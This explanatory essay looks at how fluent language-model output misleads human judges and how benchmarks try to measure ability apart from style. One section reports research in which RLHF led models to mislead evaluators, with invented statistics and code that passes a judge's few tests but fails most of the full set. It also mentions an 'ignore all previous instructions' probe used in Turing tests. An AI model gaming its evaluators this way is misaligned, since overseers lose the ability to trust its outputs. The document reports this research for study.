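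GPT-5.2 achieved its programming score on LiveCodeBench Pro's problems for the third quarter of 2025, and the benchmark changes its problems over time. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that models may score lower on later sets, but that the answer to its question can no longer be below 33 per cent. According to a reader's comment on the post, the set had only 15 hard problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The experts probably did underestimate progress, but the measured gap is only about three problems, since a score of 14 per cent would have meant solving about two. A model with a 14 per cent chance of solving each problem independently would solve five or more about 5 per cent of the time.

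## Experiments on how fluent text misleads its judges

Most people who use a language model never see its loss or benchmark scores, so they judge it by what it writes. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that followed hand-written rules. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. Some users nevertheless credited it with human qualities, a tendency researchers now call the ELIZA effect.

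Fluency is usually a fair sign of competence in people, who rarely write well about a subject without knowing something about it. How much a reader should infer from fluent text depends on how often the same writer is fluent when wrong:

odds(right | fluent) = odds(right) × P(fluent | right) / P(fluent | wrong).

Suppose human writers are fluent 80 per cent of the time when they are right and 10 per cent of the time when they are wrong. A reader who started with even odds should be 89 per cent confident in a fluent answer. If a model is fluent 99 per cent of the time when it is right and 97 per cent when it is wrong, a fluent answer should raise the reader's confidence only from 50 to 50.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but pretraining rewards a model for fluent text whether or not the text is true, so formal competence is much weaker evidence of functional competence in a model than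 in a person.

### Models that learned to sound like ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models almost matched it. Vicuna's developers claimed that their model reached 90 per cent of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these gains were real.

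Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and Meta's open model LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) to imitate ChatGPT. They used up to 150 million tokens of training data, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They judged about 70 per cent of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

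That figure includes ties, so it doesn't mean that the workers preferred the imitation. If they had called 40 per cent of the pairs equal and chosen the imitation in half of the rest, the figure would also have been 70 per cent. Still, matching ChatGPT would have been remarkable for a model of this size.

Benchmarks gave a different picture. The researchers tested general knowledge, programming and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google. Training on the broad collection of conversations did not improve accuracy on any of these tests, and sometimes lowered it. These are the scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31:

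| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT questions and answers like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

The imitation models learned ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13 per cent of the time, and the version trained on the most data did so 81 per cent of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT contained a list 83 per cent of the time. GPT-4 rated 57 per cent of the original LLaMA's answers as authoritative in tone, and 98 per cent of the answers from the version trained on the most data.

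One of the prompts asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both are ways of training a program, called a policy, to choose actions that earn rewards. After an action a in a situation s, REINFORCE makes the action more likely in proportion to the total reward G that follows:

change ∝ G × ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses the action, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to adjust the policy to make that action more likely. The drawback is that G varies a lot for reasons unrelated to the action. An actor-critic method adds a second component, the critic, which estimates the reward V(s) to expect in that situation. The policy, now called the actor, learns from the difference, G − V(s) in the simplest version. If the critic expects 98 and the reward is 95, REINFORCE still strengthens the action, with a weight of 95. The actor-critic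 method weakens it, with a weight of −3. Subtracting the expected reward makes the updates less noisy, so learning is more stable.

ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and mentioned the critic, the comparison with expected reward and the more stable updates. The imitation model's answer had the same layout, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary beginning "Overall", but all four differences were wrong. Two of them claimed that REINFORCE has a separate critic and a separate actor for each action, although standard REINFORCE has no critic and only one policy. The third claimed that one method learns "the policy and actor" together while the other learns them separately, but the actor is the policy. The last again claimed that REINFORCE relies on a critic's estimate.

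A reader who knows that REINFORCE has no critic can immediately reject two of the four items. Even a reader who knows nothing about the subject could catch the third, because the answer's first sentence already equated the actor with the policy. But catching it requires comparing sentences, and a crowd worker reading two long answers may notice only that both look equally expert.

The workers' ratings may partly reflect a real improvement, since the imitation models stayed on task while the original models often ignored instructions. The researchers had also removed programming prompts from the human comparison because crowd workers could not check them reliably, so the ratings and the benchmarks measured partly different things. Varying the amount of training data gave better evidence that the ratings missed something. Training on more conversations made the models sound more like ChatGPT,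 but their ratings soon levelled off and their accuracy did not improve. Using a larger base model raised both ratings and accuracy.

### Imitating the reasoning as well as the answer

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to extract what it learned in pretraining, and that broad imitation could not close the gap with the stronger model being imitated without an enormous amount of data. Many people remember the paper for the simpler claim that imitation transfers style but not ability, which later work on reasoning models contradicted.

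In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 along with smaller models that it had distilled from R1 by fine-tuning them on R1's output, including the chains of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, while GPT-4o scored 9.3 per cent. Each AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a confident tone can't raise the score. The distilled model also did much better than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning alone.

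Distillation also worked at the model sizes that Gudibande and colleagues had used. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists AIME scores of 55.5 per cent for the distilled model with 7 billion parameters and 28.9 per cent for the one with 1.5 billion. But both started from versions of Alibaba's Qwen model already specialised in mathematics, so better base models may explain much of the difference from 2023.

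A surprisingly small number of examples can be enough for a large model. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) describes s1-32B, which its developers trained on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. It beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27 per cent on competition mathematics. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares Qwen models of several sizes trained on the same 1,000 examples with DeepSeek's distilled models, which had far more:

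| Parameters | MATH, 1,000 examples | MATH, DeepSeek's distilled model | AIME, 1,000 examples | AIME, DeepSeek's distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 43% | 82% | 7% | 40% |
| 7 billion | 74% | 88% | 10% | 37% |
| 14 billion | 79% | 90% | 23% | 59% |
| 32 billion | 87% | 91% | 37% | 83% |

The small data set was nearly enough for the largest model on MATH, an easier set of problems, but fell well short on AIME at every model size. Individual AIME scores are unreliable because the test has so few questions, which probably explains why DeepSeek's smallest model appears to beat the next larger one. The comparison varies the starting models as well as the number of examples.

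Unlike in plain imitation, developers can also check the answers before training on them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training*, verified the responses in their data, most of which came from R1. With supervised fine-tuning alone, their 32-billion-parameter model beat DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size on four benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

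These results fit the 2023 data better than they fit the 2023 slogan. Even then, training on questions like those in Natural Questions had raised LLaMA's score, so imitation could already transfer ability when the examples concentrated on one task. General conversations show how ChatGPT lays out an answer but contain little of what it knows about any one subject, whereas reasoning traces show each step of a method. A long chain of thought is in one sense a style of writing, but it also lets a model solve problems it could not solve in a single pass. The finding about human judges still holds, since the crowd workers gave high ratings to models that had not become more knowledgeable.

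### Confident wording hides errors

The imitation models differed from ChatGPT in many ways at once, so the experiment could not show which features of an answer influenced the workers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied one feature at a time. They gave several models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. Other instructions varied the complexity of the language. The models summarised news articles, described products and answered "how to" questions. Crowd workers checked 1,500 answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of them themselves.

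| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers and the researchers ranked the styles in opposite orders. The workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The instructions told the workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so they had the means to find these errors.

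The figures are less certain than they look in the table. With about 60 checked answers for each instruction, the difference between 12.5 and 24.6 per cent is only seven or eight answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing for. They noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, so the instruction changed more than the tone. But even if all three styles had the same true error rate, the crowd workers would still have reported fewer errors as the answers became more assertive.

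In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of workers to look for ten kinds of error and another to rate the same answers from 1 to 5. A refusal to answer lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a single rating can hide them. The researchers also mixed in answers to the wrong question. Workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual, though answering the wrong question doesn't make an answer less true. The workers' general impression of each answer seems to have influenced their judgment of the details.

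Similar biases affect how people judge one another. Hosking and colleagues cite research in which listeners found non-native speakers less credible. The same bias can make a language model seem more credible on every subject, because its text reads like a native speaker's even where its knowledge is poor.

### Training a model on people's approval

If raters overlook certain errors, training a model to please them may teach it to make those errors. Hosking and colleagues found tentative evidence of this in Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Llama 2 was more assertive than other models whose answers received the same quality ratings. But the models also differed in other ways, so this training may not have caused the difference in assertiveness.

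In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared the same models before and after RLHF. For a reading task, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, chose one and argued for it. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For a programming task, a code model of similar size wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one. They could run the program and write their own tests.

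The researchers based the reward for the reading task on human judgments, either evaluations of similar arguments or votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because their judges usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

Training raised the share of answers that the judges approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely changed how many were correct.

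| Task and source of reward | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained with the first reward, its arguments led readers to choose the wrong one of the two options more than half the time, so they would have done better by guessing at random.

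Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss, since it might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, which a judge cited as a reason for agreeing. The programming model, after training, wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions. Judges found this harder to read and relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test its judge wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. The program the model wrote for the same problem before training passed 58 per cent of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

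Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness does not explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the models misled judges far less often. The problem was therefore the gap between what earned the reward and what was correct, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

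The programming reward made that gap unusually wide, since a developer with a full set of tests would normally use all of them. The models were also small, and the time limits were tight. But one of the reading experiments used the kind of preference votes that developers ordinarily collect to improve chatbots, which nobody had designed to reward deception.

### Longer explanations and greater confidence

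Preference training can change an answer in many ways, and length is one of the easiest to study. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Each person read 40 questions with the model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well people separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. People who read the models' normal explanations scored about 0.6. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful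 information about which answers were likely to be wrong, and the explanations did not convey it.

The researchers then varied the explanations. Some began "I am sure", others "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Some were long, some were short and some gave no reasons. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones. People were more confident when the explanation was longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons.

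People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This finding needs some caution because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got only 55 per cent of its set right, so a person who correctly expected it to do better on ordinary questions would have looked overconfident here. The AUC avoids this problem because it depends only on how people ranked the answers.

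Wording about certainty, unlike length, could help people judge answers. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and their AUC rose. They calculated this from existing responses rather than testing it on new people. The improvement also depends on the model's internal confidence being informative, and post-training can make that confidence less reliable.

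### From one good answer to the next task

Users usually generalize from the answers they see. After seeing a model explain a contract well, they may let it draft one. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalize in this way. They asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked them to revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments across 79 tasks, from mathematics to moral philosophy.

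For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change anyone's estimate for the other. An answer about a television comedy, for example, was unlikely to affect expectations about arithmetic. The changes that did occur were consistent enough for BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would produce them. Wrong answers were more likely than right ones to change a person's estimate.

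A language model's success on one question is often a poor guide to whether it will answer a similar or easier one. Llama 2 worked out where one player in a football team ended up after a series of swaps, then failed an almost identical question about another player. It also correctly answered a question about saving and spending that required some calculation, but got a basic sum wrong. Someone who saw a student solve the harder problem would reasonably expect the student to get the sum right.

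A more capable model can therefore give worse results in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do advanced calculus, but not elementary calculus. A user may see that the first model is limited and give it only arithmetic, so every answer is right. The same user may trust the second with all three subjects. If the questions are evenly divided among them, a third of its answers will be wrong.

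To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared eight models' answers with the expectations that BERT predicted people would have. They scored each expectation b, a probability between 0 and 1, by

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't. A larger α puts more weight on cases where the model is wrong, as a cautious user would. When α was 1, which suits a user who relies on a model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best. When α was 99, which suits a user who wants to be 99 per cent sure, they fitted GPT-4 worst.

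The second result is weaker than it sounds because the rescaled scores of all eight models in the high-stakes case lay between 0.379 and 0.392, so their order could easily depend on which questions the researchers sampled. The participants also judged an unnamed model, and people may have learned more since then about where chatbots fail. The stronger finding is that people judge language models using expectations better suited to humans.

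### Rankings by preference

Companies often advertise their models' positions on Chatbot Arena. A user types a prompt, reads two answers and votes for one before learning which models wrote them. A statistical model then gives each language model a strength s so that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

The blind comparison keeps users from voting for a famous name, but an attractive layout can still sway them. Wen and colleagues point out that the voters are mostly anonymous and untrained, and may spend only a minute on a comparison. A model could rise in the ranking by becoming more convincing without becoming more accurate.

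In August 2024 the site's operators introduced style control, which added terms to the formula for differences in length and in formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists. A model's strength score then excluded the advantage that these features predicted. Suppose model A beats model B in 62 per cent of votes, which corresponds to a difference in strength of 0.49. If A's longer, more heavily formatted answers account for 0.40 of that, the remaining 0.09 means that A would be expected to win only 52 per cent of votes if the styles were equal. The adjustment moved several small models with long, heavily formatted answers down the ranking.

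Style control corrects only for features that somebody has measured. Adjusting for the number of headings doesn't correct for an assertive tone or an invented statistic. Style control may also correct too much, because a longer answer sometimes wins by including something useful that the shorter one left out.

In April 2025 Meta promoted its new Llama 4 Maverick model with a score that put it second on Chatbot Arena. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, and which wrote long, chatty answers with many emojis. It was not the version developers could download. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. When they added the public version, it ranked far lower. Voters may honestly have preferred the experimental version's answers, but its rank was a poor guide to the model Meta had released, and an even poorer guide to how well either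 version could program.

Replacing the human voters with a language model doesn't necessarily help. Gudibande and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare the imitation models with ChatGPT. Its ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', though they favoured ChatGPT slightly more, and it gave high marks to models that had acquired ChatGPT's style without its knowledge. This is only one judge from 2023, and a model that can run code or look up sources can check answers in ways GPT-4 could not in that experiment.

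### Passing for human

The best-known test that relies on human judges is the one Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who took turns as interrogator and human witness. The researchers analysed 1,023 five-minute rounds.

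| System | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a persona | 21% |

If interrogators could not tell the machine from the person, they would choose the machine as the human 50 per cent of the time. In both groups, they chose GPT-4.5 with a persona over the real human significantly more often than that. ELIZA's low score shows that they were not just guessing.

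This is good evidence that a language model can stand in for a stranger in a short conversation, which matters for fraud and for any job that consists of brief chats. But we can infer little from it about what else the model can do. The persona was a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who used slang, wrote replies of a few words and did not know much about the world. Adding this description doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without changing its weights, partly by hiding what the model knew. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA at almost any useful task, yet interrogators judged it to be human no more often.

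Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of rounds and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They most often based their verdicts on style, such as a typo or a natural turn of phrase. Some took ELIZA for a person because it seemed too rude to be an AI. Polished, well-informed prose had become a sign of a machine, and verdicts were among the most accurate when interrogators judged a witness human for not knowing something.

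Jones and Bergen argue that stylistic tricks cannot be the whole explanation, because the model had to seem more human than a real person in each round. That is a fair point about social skill, but it doesn't support inferences about other abilities or about how the model would behave in a real person's place. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) warn researchers who use language models to play people in simulated societies that believable dialogue does not make a model a valid representation of how people decide. A simulation could therefore look realistic and still give the wrong answer when conditions change.

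### Better judges, and when style matters

These experiments mostly used judges who were in a hurry or knew little about the subject, and some evidence suggests that better conditions help. For Wen and colleagues' reading task, groups of three to five people wrote the answer key after reading the same passages without a time limit, so people were able to answer the questions. Hosking and colleagues found many errors that their crowd workers had missed, and suggest using trained, well-paid raters or carefully combining several people's judgments. Expert graders have also caught convincing but wrong proofs that models wrote for mathematical olympiad problems.

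The programmers could run the code, but a few simple tests were not enough to expose programs trained to pass such tests. The benchmark's own tests, about 34 for each problem, did expose them. Familiarity with chatbots may not help judges much. In the Turing test, people who studied language models or used chatbots every day were no better than others at spotting the models. Interrogators did best when they tried something unusual, such as a strange remark or an instruction to ignore all previous instructions.

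Style can also be part of quality. An accurate product description still fails if nobody wants to read it. The imitation models' new behaviours included following instructions and producing less toxic text, which are useful even in a model that has learned no new facts. Style can indicate accuracy too. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in 18.6 per cent of answers written in complex language and 25.0 per cent of those written in simple language, though these figures also come from small samples.

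A clear style can even make errors easier to find. Before preference training, Wen and colleagues' model often wrote incorrect programs, but it divided them into short, named functions, so judges could see which function contained the mistake.

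## Tests that try to separate ability from fluent answers

Benchmarks with answer keys avoid some of the mistakes that human judges make, because a confident tone doesn't affect the score. But a score on a benchmark named for an ability, such as arithmetic or planning, depends on more than that ability. A model may answer correctly because it remembers the question or knows a method that works only in the usual form of the task. A model that has the ability may still answer wrongly because of the format, because it couldn't write out intermediate steps, or because the question had no correct answer.

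### Changing one rule of a familiar task

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took tasks that models did well and changed a condition that writers usually take for granted. They describe a task as a function f_w that turns an input into an output under conditions w, which for addition include counting in base 10. A model that has learned addition in general should still add well in other bases, while one that has learned only base-10 addition should do worse.

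Addition in base 9 follows the procedure children learn at school, except that the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. So 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. Seven and two make nine, which leaves 0 and carries 1, and then two, six and the carried 1 make nine again.

The eleven tasks also included a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and well-known melodies in a different key. Since a model might miss the changed rule, Wu and colleagues added comprehension checks. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one, and a model that answers 10 after 8 has at least registered the rule.

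GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 all did substantially worse on the altered versions. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. In the drawing task, where models wrote programs to draw an object, GPT-3.5's programs were valid 99 per cent of the time when the object was upright but 62 per cent of the time when it was upside down. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so misunderstanding the altered rules explains little of its drop in scores.

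But the models did more than recite. They mostly beat chance on the altered tasks, and those that did better on the usual version of a task tended to do better on the altered one. Sixteen worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap in arithmetic without closing it. Models also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. McCoy and colleagues similarly found that models did better on common variants of ciphers than on rare ones, and that they made more errors when the correct answer was improbable.

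Some altered tasks may also be harder. Base 11 needs an extra digit. A musician asked for the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may have to recall the note in the original key and then transpose it, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues expected people to cope if they had enough time, but didn't test any people. The models they tested are from 2023, and o1's results on rare ciphers suggest that training for reasoning shrinks such gaps considerably.

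### Writing new questions

Researchers can test whether a model remembers particular questions by writing new ones for the same task. The GSM8K problems have been public since 2021, so later models may have trained on them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on about 1,200 new problems of similar difficulty, written by people. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the strongest models showed little or no drop.

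Models that gave the text of the old problems a higher probability tended to have larger drops in score, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. This suggests that memorization caused part of the drop, though most of the variation between models has some other explanation. The new problems might also have been slightly harder despite the matching. The method also limits how much of a model's score contamination can explain. A model that scores 70 per cent on the old problems and 62 per cent on equally hard new ones can do most of what its original score implied.

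*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar sign in AIME, a school mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 papers than on the 2024 ones, but models did worse, perhaps because their training data contained the older questions. An AIME paper has only 15 questions, so this is weaker evidence than a test of 1,200 new problems. Contamination has also affected harder tests, including SWE-bench Verified.

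### Small changes to stories about beliefs

A model may have learned a type of story from its training data even if the data didn't include the exact wording. Psychologists have published false-belief stories for decades as tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that the latest version of GPT-3 solved 93 per cent of such tasks, about the same share as nine-year-old children. He suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of better language skills.

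In one kind of story, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", so she should expect chocolate. Tomer Ullman replied in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) with a version in which the bag is transparent. Sam could see the popcorn, but the model still answered that she believed the bag held chocolate. It made the same mistake when Sam couldn't read the label. Ullman argued that failures on such easy variants should outweigh a high average score.

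These failures show that the model did not track beliefs reliably, but they don't show where it went wrong. It may have ignored what Sam could see, or failed to infer that people can see through transparent plastic. Asking it directly whether Sam can see the popcorn would help separate the two explanations.

Kosinski's peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), used a stricter test. Each of its 40 tasks had eight versions, including some in which the character's belief was true, and a model solved a task only if it got all eight right. The GPT-3 model that had scored 93 per cent now solved only 20 per cent of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, similar to six-year-olds. All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the fall, because a model that got 82 per cent of the versions right would solve only 20 per cent of the tasks if its errors were independent.

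*Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) found a failure with a different cause. GPT-4 did poorly at recognising a faux pas, in which a speaker offends someone without knowing a relevant fact. It often replied that the story didn't give enough information to tell whether the speaker knew. When the researchers asked which was more likely, GPT-4 usually answered correctly. Its low score on the original question reflected a reluctance to commit itself rather than a lack of understanding.

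Scores still depend heavily on how a test is set up. *Think Fast* (2026) tests models that must answer without a chain of thought. On a set of Sally-Anne (false-belief) problems, GPT-5.4 had a normalised accuracy of 21.9 per cent, compared with 38.0 per cent for the much older GPT-4o. Repeating the question in the prompt added no information, yet it raised GPT-5.4's score by 14 to 22 points. It did not help GPT-4o. GPT-5.4's low score is therefore weak evidence of what it can do when it can reason before answering.

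### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Teachers often ask for a definition because a person who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. Vafa and colleagues found that people carry such expectations over to language models. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then failed to produce words that rhymed. When asked about its attempt, it recognised that the words did not rhyme.

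The paper names this pattern after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them, and defines it formally. Let f be an interpretation of a concept, a function that marks each relevant piece of text as a valid use of the concept or an invalid one, and let f* be the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore choose a small set of questions S, called a keystone, that only people with the correct interpretation will answer correctly. A model has potemkin understanding if

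f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*.

A model can pass a test and still misunderstand the concept. An exam designed for people is therefore a valid test of a model only if it catches every way the model could misunderstand the concept, including ways people don't.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models could apply concepts they had defined correctly. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and judged 94.2 per cent of the definitions correct. The models then had to classify examples of each concept, write new ones and edit existing ones. The potemkin rate is the share of wrong answers on concepts that the model had defined correctly. Classification questions had two possible answers, so a model could get half of them right by guessing. The researchers therefore doubled the error rate for these questions, so that a potemkin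 rate of 1 means the model did no better than chance.

| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Writing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

The models classified nearly three quarters of the examples correctly, so the figure of 0.55 does not mean that they failed on more than half of the questions. Their accuracy is still far below what a reader would expect from their definitions.

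The study did not give the same tasks to people, so it has no human error rate to compare with the 40 per cent. This matters because a potemkin is supposed to be a pattern of answers that no human would give, yet plenty of students can state the quadratic formula and then misuse it. Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge this example and partly address the problem in two ways. In a simulation, they required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, and found that this made its further answers only modestly more reliable. They also give examples of errors that a person who understood the concept would not make.

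The researchers also automated the test. A model that answered a benchmark question correctly had to write related questions, answer them and then grade its own answers. It failed when its grade disagreed with its answer. The average failure rate, again doubled, was 0.62, so about 31 per cent of the grades disagreed with the answers. The researchers call this a lower bound, because a model may also approve its own mistakes.

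In one example, a model wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then rejected that answer when grading it. The measure therefore combines two skills, applying a concept and grading answers.

A separate test measured incoherence by having models judge whether their own examples fitted the concept. Lower scores are better, and 1 means no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. On the automated test, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, with 0.66 against 0.46. Because the two tests rank the models in opposite order, they are unlikely to measure a single property called understanding. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't describe current ones. The finding that a correct definition is weak evidence of correct use doesn't depend on the exact rates,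 and anyone can check it on a new model by asking for examples.

### When the format hides an ability

Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word. A test that required them to speak would miss what they know. Psychologists call such extra requirements task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, investigated whether task demands affect weaker models more than stronger ones.

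Researchers tested 13 open base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using an easier and a harder format for the same ability. In one comparison, a model either had to write the answer or only had to give it a higher probability than the alternatives. In the other, the researchers either asked the model which of two sentences was more grammatical or checked which one it gave the higher probability. The question is harder because the model has to understand it as well as know the grammar.

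For most of the tests, they measured the demand gap as a difference in log odds:

gap = log[a_easy / (1 − a_easy)] − log[a_hard / (1 − a_hard)],

where a is accuracy in each format. Suppose a small model scores 60 per cent in the easy format and 10 per cent in the hard one, while a large model scores 90 and 70. The gaps are 2.6 and 1.35. An evaluator who used only the hard format would conclude that the small model almost entirely lacks the ability.

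The gap generally shrank as models grew. It also shrank during the training of OLMo 7B, whose abilities showed up earlier in the easy format. The Pythia models were an exception on several tests, possibly because they were trained on much less data. The size at which an ability seems to emerge therefore depends partly on the test's format, as well as on the scoring rules that Schaeffer and colleagues examined.

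The easy format can also overstate a model's ability. One test asked how much a coat costs if a chair and a coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer is $3 and the correct one is $1.50. In the easy format, a model succeeded if it gave $1.50 a higher probability than $3, which would happen about half the time by chance. Small models gave the correct answer slightly more probability than the tempting one, but they gave far more to other answers, so their success is poor evidence that they could solve the problem. The grammar test is more convincing, because guessing would score 50 per cent in both formats.

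### Judging models by human standards

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers often apply the distinction between competence and performance in only one direction. Researchers readily doubt that a model's success shows competence, but they accept its failures as evidence that it lacks competence. Millière and Rathkopf call this auxiliary oversight, because it overlooks obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability being tested.

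Task demands are one such obstacle, and they can differ between the people and the models being compared. One study found that people beat language models at verb agreement in sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen later gave models a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

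Too little computation can also keep a model from showing what it can do. One experimental model refines its internal state repeatedly before it produces a word. It had to complete a sentence about someone who made lamps from glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". With the same weights and the same question, it favoured "jars" after a few rounds of refinement and "glow sticks" after more.

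A network can also fail because memorised answers interfere with a general method it has learned. Small transformers trained on modular addition can develop such a method, but their scores on new sums improve only after training removes the memorised answers.

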